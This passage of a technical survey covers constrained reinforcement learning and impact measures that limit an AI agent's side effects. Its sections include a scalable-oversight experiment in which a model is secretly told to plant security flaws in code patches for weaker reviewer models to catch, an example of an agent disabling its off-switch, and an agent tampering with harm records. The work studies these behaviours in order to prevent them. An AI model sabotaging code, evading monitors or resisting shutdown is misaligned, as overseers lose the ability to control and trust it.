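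In the example with three plans, a pass-fail rule with a threshold of 0.25 selects the careful plan, which scores 0.3 with a loss of 0.2. If the *expected* loss may be at most 0.25, the best policy is to flip a fair coin between staying and the fast plan, which scores 1 with a loss of 0.5. This policy has an expected score of 0.5 and an expected loss of exactly 0.25, but half the runs lose 0.5, twice the bound, and the other half achieve nothing. The policy never uses the careful plan, because the best permitted mixture of the careful and fast plans has an expected score of about 0.42.

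Lowering the bound makes the fast plan rarer, but only a bound of zero rules it out. The agent runs the plan with probability $2B$, which is 2% at a bound of 0.01. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, make the same criticism of constrained MDPs in general: an optimal policy may combine rare catastrophes with frequent, overly cautious behaviour.

Forbidding the agent to randomise would make the careful plan the best choice in this example. But checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Szepesvári explains Eugene Feinberg's proof. For any network of one-way streets, one can build a constrained MDP in which a deterministic policy satisfies the constraints exactly when it follows a round trip that visits every junction once. Finding such a trip is a classic hard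 problem.

Forbidding random choices would not stop harmless runs from offsetting harmful ones in the expected loss. Suppose half the runs start in an empty house, where the fast plan destroys nothing, and half in a furnished one, where it loses 0.5. The plan's expected loss is 0.25, so the agent can use it every time. For the same reason, the best behaviour in one state can depend on how often the agent starts in another. In a two-state example by Szepesvári, the agent should take a seemingly forbidden action with probability 2/3 if 60% of runs start in the state where that action is available, but never if all runs start there.

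Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss at step 30 counts for $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, of its size, so a plan that destroys every option at step 30 satisfies a bound of 0.05. If only losses are discounted, an agent can also gain by waiting seven steps before running the fast plan, which gives a discounted loss of $0.5 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.24$ and the full score of 1. If rewards are discounted at the same rate, waiting earns only about 0.48, and the coin flip is slightly better.

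In tasks that always end, the designer can leave the costs undiscounted. This complicates the mathematics if the reward still has a discount factor, because one occupancy measure no longer gives both totals. Feinberg also showed that checking feasibility is NP-hard, even for randomised policies, when there are many constraints with different discount factors.

### The weight that a constraint implies

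A constraint implies a price for option loss. To find it, one subtracts the overrun from the reward at a rate $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and lets the agent choose the best policy at that rate:

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \; V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(V_c(\pi) - B\bigr),$$

where $V_r$ and $V_c$ are the expected total reward and cost. For a fixed $\lambda$ this is the ordinary weighted penalty, apart from the constant $\lambda B$. A policy that respects the bound has no overrun, so $g(\lambda)$ is never below the best score that the constraint permits. The multiplier that makes $g$ smallest gives the tightest estimate of that score.

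In the three-plan example with $B = 0.25$, $g$ is 0.75 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.5 at $\lambda = 2$ and 0.75 at $\lambda = 3$. The minimum is at $\lambda = 2$, where $g$ equals the expected score of the coin flip. With a multiplier of 2, raising $B$ by 0.01 raises the best expected score by 0.02. In the five-state house at $B = 0.2$, the multiplier is about 2.2, which is the penalty weight at which a robot with an ordinary penalty switches from the corridor to the detour.

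Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the smallest $g(\lambda)$ equals the best constrained score if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its bound (Slater's condition). The proof relies on the fact that any weighted average of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. By mixing two policies, an agent can therefore achieve any combination of score and cost on the straight line between them. This makes the curve of best score against bound concave, even if the curve for single plans is not. If the agent in the three-plan example has to commit to one plan, its best permitted score is 0.3 while the smallest $g$ is still 0.5, a gap of 0.2.

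The theorem does not guarantee that an agent with the right fixed weight will respect the bound. At a weight of 2, staying, the fast plan and every mixture of the two have a net score of 0. The agent could run the fast plan every time and lose twice the permitted amount, or stay every time and achieve nothing. At this weight, it has no reason to prefer choosing between them with a fair coin. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt.

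Most learning algorithms for constrained MDPs therefore keep adjusting the multiplier. After each round of training they raise it if the measured cost is above the bound and lower it otherwise:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V_c - B)\bigr),$$

with a small step size $\eta$. In the three-plan example, an agent that fully adapts to each new multiplier picks the fast plan whenever $\lambda$ is below 2 and stays whenever it is above. The multiplier settles near 2, but the policy keeps switching between the two extremes, so what the final policy does depends on when training stops. In a simulation with one state and two actions, Szepesvári found the same oscillation when the multiplier changed slowly and the policy quickly, which is the usual arrangement. With the speeds reversed, the policy converged to the right mixture, though slowly and after some swings. He knew of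 no complete proof that this works in general. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead makes the multiplier part of the state, so the agent can learn how to behave at each value.

Paternain and colleagues describe further limits of their result. Computing $g$ requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every weight, which may be intractable. With a neural network as the policy, the result holds only up to an error that depends on how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. Commonly used networks output only an average action and sometimes a variance, so they generally cannot imitate every policy. In a small gridworld with a safe bridge and a shorter, unsafe one, the agent learned to take the safe bridge, but it learned no successful policy when the grid was described very coarsely. The constraint required the agent to avoid the unsafe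 bridge with 99% probability, which still allows a 1% chance of taking it.

The result also assumes one known set of transition probabilities. A cautious designer may want the cost limit to hold for every world model in some range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is above zero for a range of models and shrinks to zero when the range narrows to a single model. An algorithm that only tunes multipliers may therefore miss the best policy when the model is uncertain, which is when a guarantee would be most useful.

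### Whether one reward function is enough

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If the hypothesis is right, a well-chosen reward should be able to express anything a constrained MDP can. The obvious candidate is the merged reward $r - \lambda^* c$, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier.

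Szepesvári objects that the merged reward can have an optimal policy that does not solve the constrained problem. The merged reward defines an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in some constrained MDPs every deterministic policy is either forbidden or worse than the best randomised one. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints of this kind, although methods for ordinary MDPs remain useful inside algorithms that keep adjusting the multiplier. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion for a wider class of goals, those that are convex functions of the occupancy measure. No reward function that stays fixed over time can express all of these goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions under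 which the hypothesis holds.

The argument is sound but has limited relevance to side effects. It shows that a single reward cannot make an agent strictly prefer the coin flip, but a designer who wants to limit damage in each run does not want the coin flip anyway. It also assumes that the states and actions stay the same. A pass-fail rule is easier to reduce to reward maximisation because removing everything that fails leaves an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy.

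### Constructions that give a hard rule

The linear program needs only a small change to enforce a rule in every run. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, plan for a robot that must not change certain features of a house, such as a clean carpet, unless it knows that its user doesn't mind. They add the constraint

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every forbidden state } s \text{ and every action } a.$$

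For option loss, the forbidden states are those with a loss above the threshold $d$. Occupancies cannot be negative, so safe runs cannot offset unsafe ones, and if the expected number of visits to a state is zero, the agent has no chance of ever visiting it. This also holds with discounting, since even a visit at step 30 makes the occupancy positive. In the five-state house with $d = 0.1$, both states with a broken vase are forbidden. Visits to them must equal the arrivals from elsewhere, so the program also sets the use of the corridor to zero, and the robot takes the passage.

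The designer can get the same result by deleting every action that might lead to a forbidden state. A state from which every path fails then becomes forbidden too, so the designer has to repeat the process backwards. Zhang, Durfee and Singh mention this alternative, along with a heavy penalty for unsafe states. They warn that exact linear programming can be intractable for large MDPs, and that approximate methods that scale may not guarantee safety or the best result. Szepesvári says that with an external safety filter, the learning algorithm only has to maximise reward, but someone has to design a filter that works.

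Forbidding states is enough when the threshold applies to each state separately. If it applies to the total loss over a run, whether a step passes depends on how much the agent has already used up. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add the remaining budget to the state. It starts at $B$, and each step subtracts that step's cost and adjusts for discounting, by the formula for a cumulative budget given earlier. If the budget is ever negative, the agent incurs an infinite cost:

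$$\tilde c(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} \text{the ordinary task cost} & \text{if } z \ge 0, \\ +\infty & \text{if } z < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the remaining budget. Since no cost is negative, a run that has exceeded its budget can't recover, and checking at every step is the same as checking the total. Any policy with a finite expected cost then stays within the budget with probability one. In the three-plan example with a budget of 0.25, the fast plan would leave the budget at $-0.25$, so the agent picks the careful plan.

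The larger state also lets the agent take a risky shortcut early and become more careful as it uses up its budget. Under the standard approach, the policy sees only the ordinary state, so it must act the same way whether the agent has used none of its budget or nearly all of it. Existing learning algorithms need no modification, because only the environment changes, and Sootla and colleagues found that a policy trained with one budget could also work with others. However, tracking the budget multiplies the number of states. If a planner distinguishes 100 levels of budget, the five-state house has 500 states.

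Computers cannot learn from infinite penalties, so in practice Sootla and colleagues use a large finite number $n$. They prove that the solutions approach the ideal one as $n$ grows, but for any given $n$ the agent may still accept a small risk of going over budget. Suppose that going over budget brings a penalty of 100, and that one plan scores 0.2 more than the best safe plan but has a 0.1% chance of going over. The expected penalty is 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 gain, so the agent takes the risk.

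### What learning algorithms guarantee

All these constructions are exact if the designer has a world model and can solve it. Reinforcement learning agents usually have to learn the transition probabilities by acting, so their guarantees are weaker, and the guarantees during training differ from those for the finished policy.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove some of the strongest results for small problems. Their agent knows the rewards and costs but must learn the transitions. It repeatedly adjusts a multiplier and mixes the policies that result, which avoids being left with one extreme. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. To return a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds the cost bound by at most $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs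 a number of episodes on the order of

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{S A H^5}{\varepsilon^2 \zeta^2} \ \text{ if no excess is acceptable.}$$

Here $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the bound. With 5 states, 3 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first expression is 12 million, before constants and logarithmic factors. If the bound is 0.5 and doing nothing has zero cost, $\zeta$ is also 0.5 and the second expression is about 19 billion. Making the bound ten times tighter multiplies the second expression by 100. A ban on forbidden states, written as a cost with a bound of zero, leaves no margin, so $\zeta$ is 0, Slater's condition fails, and the guarantee disappears.

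Even the stricter guarantee concerns the expected cost of the finished policy, so it would allow the coin flip, and it holds only with high probability. During training, Liu and colleagues limit the total excess cost over all episodes, where an episode below the bound can cancel one above it. They note that avoiding all violations while learning often requires extra assumptions, such as a known safe action in every state. Doing nothing could be that action if the baseline is inaction.

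The evidence for agents with neural networks comes mainly from benchmarks. Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on nine simulated driving, navigation and walking tasks with a cost limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that adjusts a multiplier, ended with a typical cost above the limit on four tasks, at worst 30.5. A method that uses a logarithmic barrier to keep the agent away from the limit ended above it on eight. Their own method, CSPO, ended below it on all nine. These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest quarter of the measurements and also the highest, which matters most for safety.

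CSPO also violated the limit during training. In three of the walking and running tasks, it took about 2 to 7 rounds of training on average to bring the cost back down. Training provably approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer help and the violation is at most $\varepsilon$. The bound on the number of updates needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the permitted violation multiplies the bound by 64.

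An average below the limit says little about single runs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires measured both in a task where a simulated car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, again with a limit of 25. They trained each agent five times and tested each result in 1,000 runs:

| Agent | Average reward | Average cost | Runs above 25 | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
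| Limit on average cost, budget in the state | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Limit on excess cost, budget in the state | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| The same, trained for many budgets at once | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The first agent easily satisfies the constrained MDP, yet it exceeds the limit in more than a quarter of runs, and in those runs its cost is almost twice the limit. Adding the budget to the state does not help if the constraint still applies to the average cost. The improvement comes from limiting the expected excess, $\mathbb{E}[\max(C - 25,\, 0)]$, where $C$ is the cost of a run. If the expected excess is exactly zero, the probability of exceeding the limit is also zero, so in theory this constraint is a hard rule. In training, Moghimi and Ávila Pires had to accept a small positive excess, partly because a limit of zero leaves no margin and partly because the agent's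 estimates are imperfect. The resulting agent still exceeded the limit in 0.7% of runs, or 7,000 in a million, and earned 18% less reward than the first one.

They also found that discounting the stored budget made results substantially worse. The formula inflates early costs as time passes, so the agent has to learn about a much wider range of budgets. The benchmark also counts costs without discounting.

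A designer can also set separate limits for different kinds of damage. In a harder version of the task, another agent had separate limits for entering hazards, touching vases and setting vases in motion. With all three limits at zero, the agent was nearly useless and still unsafe, with a slightly negative average reward and an average total cost of 4.3. With each limit at 15, the total cost rose to 12.5 and the reward to 14.2.

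With a finite world model, a designer can check a policy directly instead of relying on such averages. Once training has ended and the policy is fixed, a verifier can follow every transition that has a positive probability under that policy and check whether any path reaches a forbidden state. This takes far less work than finding a good policy, and the answer does not depend on how the agent learned. For a neural network that controls a car in continuous space, the verifier can usually only compute bounds, so it may be unable to confirm that a harmless policy is safe.

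## Choosing the threshold

A pass-fail rule works only if some number separates useful plans from harmful ones. At least one useful plan must have an option loss at or below the threshold $d$, and every seriously harmful plan must lie above it:

$$\min_{x \text{ useful}} L(x) \;\le\; d \;<\; \min_{x \text{ harmful}} L(x).$$

In the five-state house with $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the detour has an option loss of 0.056 and the corridor has one of 0.542, so any threshold from 0.056 to just under 0.542 allows the detour and rules out the corridor. The designer can see this gap because the house has only five states. In a larger world nobody can list all the plans, so whatever method designers use to choose a threshold, they have to assume that a gap exists and look for it indirectly.

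### Whether the gap exists

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a general measure can produce such a gap. In online discussions of attainable utility preservation, he argued that an impact measure can hardly be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful things. A measure that gave the maximum score to every action except doing nothing would meet the first two conditions, but the agent could never act.

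One of his examples was that building AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, would have been a catastrophe if people had cared enormously about staying better than machines at Go. The program and its physical effects would have been the same as in the real world, so a measure that doesn't depend on human values must give it the same score in both cases. No single threshold can then block the program in the imaginary world and allow it in the real one, where it was harmless.

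Turner replied that nobody had yet described a terrible outcome with a low impact score, or a goal that an agent with his measure could not pursue in any low-impact way. Shah gave the example of designing a robot to care for the elderly. He expected that an agent limited by the measure either could not produce the design, or could also find some plan that passed and caused a catastrophe. Another participant thought that the world was more likely to go wrong gradually, as AI made it too complex for people to steer. Turner answered that a threshold would at least limit each agent's effect on the world. But even if their effects only add up, a thousand agents that each use a budget of 0.001 could together destroy every option.

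Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, has largely accepted Shah's point. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that a measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of values. One reason, which she had given earlier, is that a measure built on random goals may mostly track things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. But she also thought independence from values matters little in itself, as long as designing the measure is easier than teaching an agent everything people value.

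This seems right for an agent with a narrow job. The designer of a household robot can list the options that matter in a house, and then there is plausibly a gap between the side effects of carrying a box and those of wrecking the room. The objection is much stronger for an agent with open-ended tasks, because some of the most useful things it could do, such as inventing a new technology, also change what everyone else can do.

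### Why zero is usually too low

A threshold of zero would avoid the search for a number, but TurnTrout proved in 2018 that it rules out most useful work if the measure covers enough goals. Let $Q_u(a)$ be the best value of a utility function $u$ that the agent can still expect to reach after action $a$. If an action changes this value for the agent's own utility function $u_A$ compared with doing nothing, $Q_{u_A}(a) \ne Q_{u_A}(\varnothing)$, it also changes the value for at least one other utility function. The idea of the proof is that a helpful action makes some desirable observation more likely, and other utility functions reward that observation too.

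A reader of the original post found this proof unclear and suggested a simpler construction, which uses a utility function that is 1 for every history beginning with the action in question and 0 for every history beginning with a no-op. The action always changes the attainable value of this function, so a measure that includes all computable utility functions gives every action except the no-op a positive score.

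With a shorter list of goals, some plans can pass even a threshold of zero, as the detour in the five-state house does at $\gamma_r = 1$. Few real tasks are that reversible, because a robot uses electricity and wears out its parts.

### A reference action

To measure an impact budget in paperclips, as in TurnTrout's 2018 post, the designer builds a device that makes one when the agent sends it a signal. At every step, the agent recalculates the impact of sending the signal, and the result is the impact unit. The designer chooses only a whole number $N$, the number of units that the agent may use. The agent then scores a plan by

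$$u(\text{plan}) - \sum_k \frac{\text{Penalty}(a_k)}{N \cdot \text{unit}},$$

where the sum runs over the plan's actions $a_k$.

This is a weighted penalty, but it also enforces an upper limit, because utility lies between 0 and 1. A plan that uses more than $N$ units loses more than 1, so its score is negative. Doing nothing scores at least 0, so the agent rejects the plan, however high its utility. In one of TurnTrout's examples, the unit is 0.5, $N$ is 1, and the agent thinks it 95% likely that a person will switch it off. Disabling the switch would raise each of its attainable utilities by 0.95, which is 1.9 units, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

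Counting in units also avoids a problem with averages: adding unreachable states to the model can lower the corridor's average option loss enough to pass a fixed threshold of 0.1. Suppose the reference action in the five-state house is stepping into the passage, which has an option loss of 0.038. Reaching the kitchen through the passage then measures about 1.5 units and taking the corridor about 14.3, so any limit from 2 to 14 units per state keeps the vase whole. Adding unreachable states doesn't change these ratios.

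An agent could loosen its own limit by making the unit larger. To prevent this, TurnTrout adds a penalty of 1.01, more than any plan can earn, to every action that the agent expects to increase the unit. The designer can also set the unit to the smallest non-zero impact among 50 similar actions, and keep the smallest value ever calculated. If the unit is zero, every action except the no-op gets the 1.01 penalty and the agent stops.

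Shah objected that these rules could bar ordinary actions. People may fully accept the agent making a paperclip but become slightly more likely to switch it off if it does anything else. Suppose making a paperclip has an impact of 0.0001, and an unfamiliar but harmless action raises the chance of shutdown by one percentage point. Shutdown reduces every attainable utility to zero, so the action can have an impact of up to 0.01, or 100 units. Turner expected such effects and partly welcomed them, because they discourage the agent from doing things people would disapprove of. Shah also expected that the rule against increasing the unit would eliminate about half of all actions, since almost anything the agent does will shift its estimate of the unit slightly up or down. Turner accepted that this was a serious point.

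The reference action provides a unit for measuring impact, but it doesn't determine how many units to allow. Nobody knows in advance whether fetching a box takes three paperclips' worth of impact or three million.

### Raising the threshold gradually

The designer can instead start with a tiny threshold and raise it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if the steps are small enough that a satisfactory plan appears before a catastrophic one. In his 2020 post, TurnTrout called the necessary margin a buffer. If a satisfactory plan appears by the time the allowance reaches $R_1$, and no catastrophic plan can appear before $R_2$, then the agent has an $\alpha$-buffer when

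$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} \ge 1 + \alpha.$$

With a threshold, a plan becomes available exactly when the allowance reaches its impact. The condition therefore requires the lowest-impact catastrophic plan to have at least $1+\alpha$ times the impact of a satisfactory one. In the earlier three-plan example, the careful plan has an option loss of 0.2 and the fast plan 0.5. If the fast plan is the catastrophe, the ratio is 2.5 and $\alpha$ is 1.5.

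The buffer determines how quickly the designer can raise the threshold without skipping the safe range. Multiplying the threshold by any factor below $1+\alpha$ at each step is slow enough. Starting from 0.0001, a designer who doubles the threshold eleven times reaches 0.205, and the agent picks the careful plan. Adding 0.0001 each time would take about 2,000 trials. Multiplying by ten would move the threshold from 0.1 straight to 1, where the agent picks the fast plan.

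A weighted penalty needs more information for the same guarantee, because a plan's first appearance also depends on its utility. Let $I_{\text{cat}}$ be a lower bound on the impact of catastrophic plans and $I_{\text{sat}}$ an upper bound on the impact of satisfactory ones. With utility between 0 and 1, let $\Delta u$ be the difference in utility between the best and worst satisfactory plans. TurnTrout's Theorem 11 guarantees an $\alpha$-buffer if

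$$\frac{I_{\text{cat}}}{I_{\text{sat}}}\,\Delta u \ge 1+\alpha.$$

If catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of satisfactory plans and $\Delta u$ is 0.3, the left side is 3, so $\alpha = 2$. With a threshold, the same impact ratio would give $\alpha = 9$ and require no estimate of utility.

A refined version of the theorem also uses the utility $u_{\text{low}}$ of the worst satisfactory plan:

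$$\frac{I_{\text{cat}} - I_{\text{sat}}}{I_{\text{sat}}} \cdot \frac{\Delta u}{1 - u_{\text{low}}} \ge 1 + \alpha.$$

With $u_{\text{low}} = 0.4$, the left side is $9 \times 0.3/0.6 = 4.5$, so $\alpha = 3.5$. The post calls this "4.5-buffering", which does not fit its own definition. One of its exercises applies the definition correctly. With a ratio of 10 and satisfactory utilities from 0.5 to 0.7, the left side is $9 \times 0.2/0.5 = 3.6$, and the stated answer is $\alpha = 2.6$.

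Another exercise in the post describes a team that has proved a buffer of 1 and plans to start with an allowance of 1. This is unsafe because the buffer is only a ratio. A satisfactory plan might first appear at an allowance of 0.005 and a catastrophic one at 0.01, so the team's first trial could be catastrophic. TurnTrout recommends starting with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time.

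The method still depends on an estimate of the impact ratio, and TurnTrout concedes that the reasoning behind this estimate will be informal. The designer must also recognise a satisfactory plan and stop there, because continuing in search of better performance uses up the buffer. A buffer that suits one task may not suit another. If a robot can carry a box with an option loss of 0.056 but needs 0.3 to repair a pipe, a threshold suited to carrying the box is too strict to allow the repair.

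### Adjusting a weight after each violation

If the agent will make many similar decisions, its record can replace some of these estimates. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces its fixed weight with one that changes after every step. It also replaces the auxiliary rewards with overseers, which can be any systems that score actions, such as smaller language models.

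At each step, the main agent proposes some actions and gives each a utility $U(a)$. One of them is a cautious baseline action $a_0$. Each overseer $i$ gives every action a score $q_i(a)$, and the penalty is the total change in these scores compared with the baseline:

$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i \bigl|\,q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\,\bigr|.$$

The system carries out the action with the highest $U(a) - \lambda_t \Delta(a)$. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates the weight:

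$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \rho).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\rho$ is the violation rate the designer will accept. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, each violation raises the weight by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless steps to offset one violation, which is a violation rate of 5%.

The guarantee follows from adding up these changes. If the average loss stayed above $\rho$, the weight would keep rising, but once it reaches some level $\bar\lambda$ the system always chooses the baseline and no more losses occur. With a starting weight $\lambda_0$ no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$, the average loss over the first $n$ steps is therefore at most

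$$\rho + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

If $\bar\lambda = 1$, $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the bound is 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.061 after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

The proof needs a baseline action that is always available and never causes a loss, and finitely many states and actions. At least one overseer must score each of the other actions differently from the baseline. The proof also assumes that the system observes every loss correctly. Delayed reports only slow the method down, and random errors average out over time, but a consistent error of up to $\sigma$ in the reported losses can permanently raise the true average loss by as much as $\sigma$.

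Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch. With probability one half, it received secret instructions to include a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten reviewers, each a separate call to the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, saw the patch and four random files from the project. The minimal patch served as the baseline and never contained a planted flaw.

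| Setting | Flawed patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The violation rates follow the targets closely, but the benefit is modest. At a target of 5%, the system solved 2.3 percentage points more issues than it would have by always choosing the minimal patch, and it deployed 15 flawed patches in the process.

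The method worked better in a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. With no oversight, the agent's violation rate was 21.5% and its average reward was 54.0. A 15% target lowered the violation rate to 12.7%, with a reward of 55.5. A 5% target lowered the rate to 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5. In another game, the 15% target reduced the violation rate from 30.0% to 12.0%, but also reduced the reward from 435 to 343.

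One experiment compared the adjustable weight with the original fixed weight in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without harming animals, whose numbers rose in summer and fell in winter. At nearly the same violation rate, about 22.5%, the agent earned a total reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed weight. The violation rate also varied much less between runs with the adjustable weight. In a 70-step summer test, the agent with the adjustable weight did less harm than the one with the fixed weight (61 against 88). In winter it did more (55 against 19), because the weight had fallen and the agent moved around more. Overman and Bayati consider this the correct trade-off, but it also shows that the agent does more harm when the target leaves room for it.

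They also compared their adjustable weight with an adjustable pass-fail rule, in which a majority of the ten reviewers had to score a patch above a threshold. Under stable conditions, both kept the violation rate close to the 5% target. When the share of thorough patches with secret instructions jumped from 20% to 80%, the violation rate rose to 18.2% with the pass-fail rule but stayed at 6.1% with the adjustable weight. The system refitted the threshold to the whole history, so it reacted slowly to the change. This slow updating, rather than the pass-fail form, may have caused the higher violation rate.

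### A violation rate is not a limit on each action

A target violation rate of 5% lets the agent violate the rule once in every twenty steps, and each violation can cause a loss of up to 1, the maximum. A pass-fail rule with a threshold of 0.05 limits the loss from each plan separately. Over 100 steps, both could permit a total loss of 5, but the target rate allows five violations that each cause the maximum loss.

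The adjustable weight also rises only after the agent has taken a harmful action. In an example from Overman and Bayati's proof, a harmful action has higher utility than the baseline by a fixed gap. If the gap and the penalty are both 1 and the weight starts at 0, then with the step size and target above, the agent takes the harmful action 11 times before it switches to the baseline. This delay is acceptable for rude replies, but it makes the method useless against harm that can happen only once. Overman and Bayati say their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and should complement a check on each action.

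One advantage of a rate is that its guarantee concerns observed losses, so it holds even if the overseers judge badly, whereas a proof about a single action holds only if the world model is right.

### Setting a fixed threshold from past runs

Statistical calibration can also produce a true pass-fail threshold. *G-CARB* (2026) does this with recorded runs in which no filter restricted the agent. For each candidate threshold, it follows every run up to the first action that the filter would have rejected, and measures the harm done before that point. With $n$ runs and harms $L_1, \dots, L_n$ between 0 and 1, it selects the largest threshold for which

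$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n L_i}{n+1} \le \text{risk budget}.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator stands for one future run that goes as badly as possible. Suppose there are 99 runs and the budget is 0.05. If three runs would have caused full harm at a threshold of 0.2 and the rest none, the left side is 0.04 and the threshold qualifies. If five would have caused full harm at 0.3, the left side is 0.06, which is over budget. With a budget of 0.01, a designer needs at least 99 runs even if none of them caused any harm.

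A designer could apply this to option loss by using the computed loss as the filter's score and asking people which runs did real harm. The calculation would also test whether the gap exists, because if harmful runs contain only actions with a low option loss, no threshold that permits useful work will qualify. But the agent first has to run without the filter, which is reckless outside a simulator. The average also has to hold for new runs, so a new task or a more capable agent requires new records.

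Thresholds set without a statistical margin exceed the risk budget much more often. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) compared several ways of setting thresholds. Selecting a threshold from measured results, without a formal guarantee, exceeded the budget in 51.7% of settings, though by only 1.17 percentage points on average. A naive rule exceeded it in 42% of settings, once by 73 points. A method that certifies a threshold only if it passes a statistical test exceeded the budget in 7.8% of settings, by 0.1 points on average, but it often certified nothing. With a budget of 5%, only 21.3% of the policies received a certificate, and the default was not to deploy the others.

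Very small limits require a lot of data. In a test with 40,000 records, *CASEL* (2026) had to add about 0.010 to the measured risk to allow for chance. The unrestricted policy had a true risk of only 0.0048, but the method could certify it only for limits of 0.015 and above, and below 0.014 it could certify nothing. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so halving it takes four times as many. Other statistical bounds are tighter when harm is rare, but a designer would still need about three million runs with no harmful ones to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million.

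### A bound on the probability of harm

A designer can avoid setting a threshold in units of option loss by limiting the probability of harm instead. Different theories of the world predict different probabilities, so Bengio and colleagues consider a set of theories that fit the evidence equally well, one of which is right. Following the majority can allow a harmful action if the correct theory is in the minority. But if the highest estimate from any of the theories is below the threshold, the true probability must be below it too.

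Some theories fit the evidence so badly that their worries should not count. The filter therefore ranks theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction $\theta$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The agent may take an action if

$$\max_{i \,\in\, \text{kept theories}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i) \le C.$$

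Let $p^*$ be the probability the filter assigns to the true theory before seeing any evidence. If $\theta < \delta\, p^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays on the list forever, so the maximum is never below the true probability of harm. This holds even if the agent's choices influence the data.

The condition explains why the cautious filters in the experiment rejected nearly everything. The experiment had $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible theories about the rewards, all equally likely at first. For a 95% guarantee, $\theta$ has to be below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005, so the filter must take into account theories that the evidence has almost ruled out. A simpler version of the bound is even worse, because it keeps every theory and divides each one's contribution by $\delta\, p^*$. Here that multiplies each contribution by 20,480, so the result can easily exceed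 1.

The threshold $C$ at least has a plain meaning, so a designer can calculate it from the total risk that people will accept. To keep the chance of harm over 25 actions to at most 5%, $C$ has to be about 0.002. A designer can also combine the method with option loss by defining harm as an option loss above $d$. The designer then has to choose both $C$ and $d$, but $C$ can come from general standards for acceptable risk.

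The filter needs reliable data about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave collecting this data to future work, but they do consider an agent that tampers with the records. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the records will show harm. Their predictions match until the records become inaccurate, after which the data favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough $\theta$, both theories stay on the list until then, so the filter can reject the first attempt at tampering if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

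### Limits learned from people

Bengio and colleagues also suggest that a mentor could show the agent harmless behaviour, which might limit the downsides of caution. Such demonstrations can also help set the threshold. If a designer records people doing 200 household chores and the largest option loss is 0.08, a threshold of 0.08 would permit all of them.

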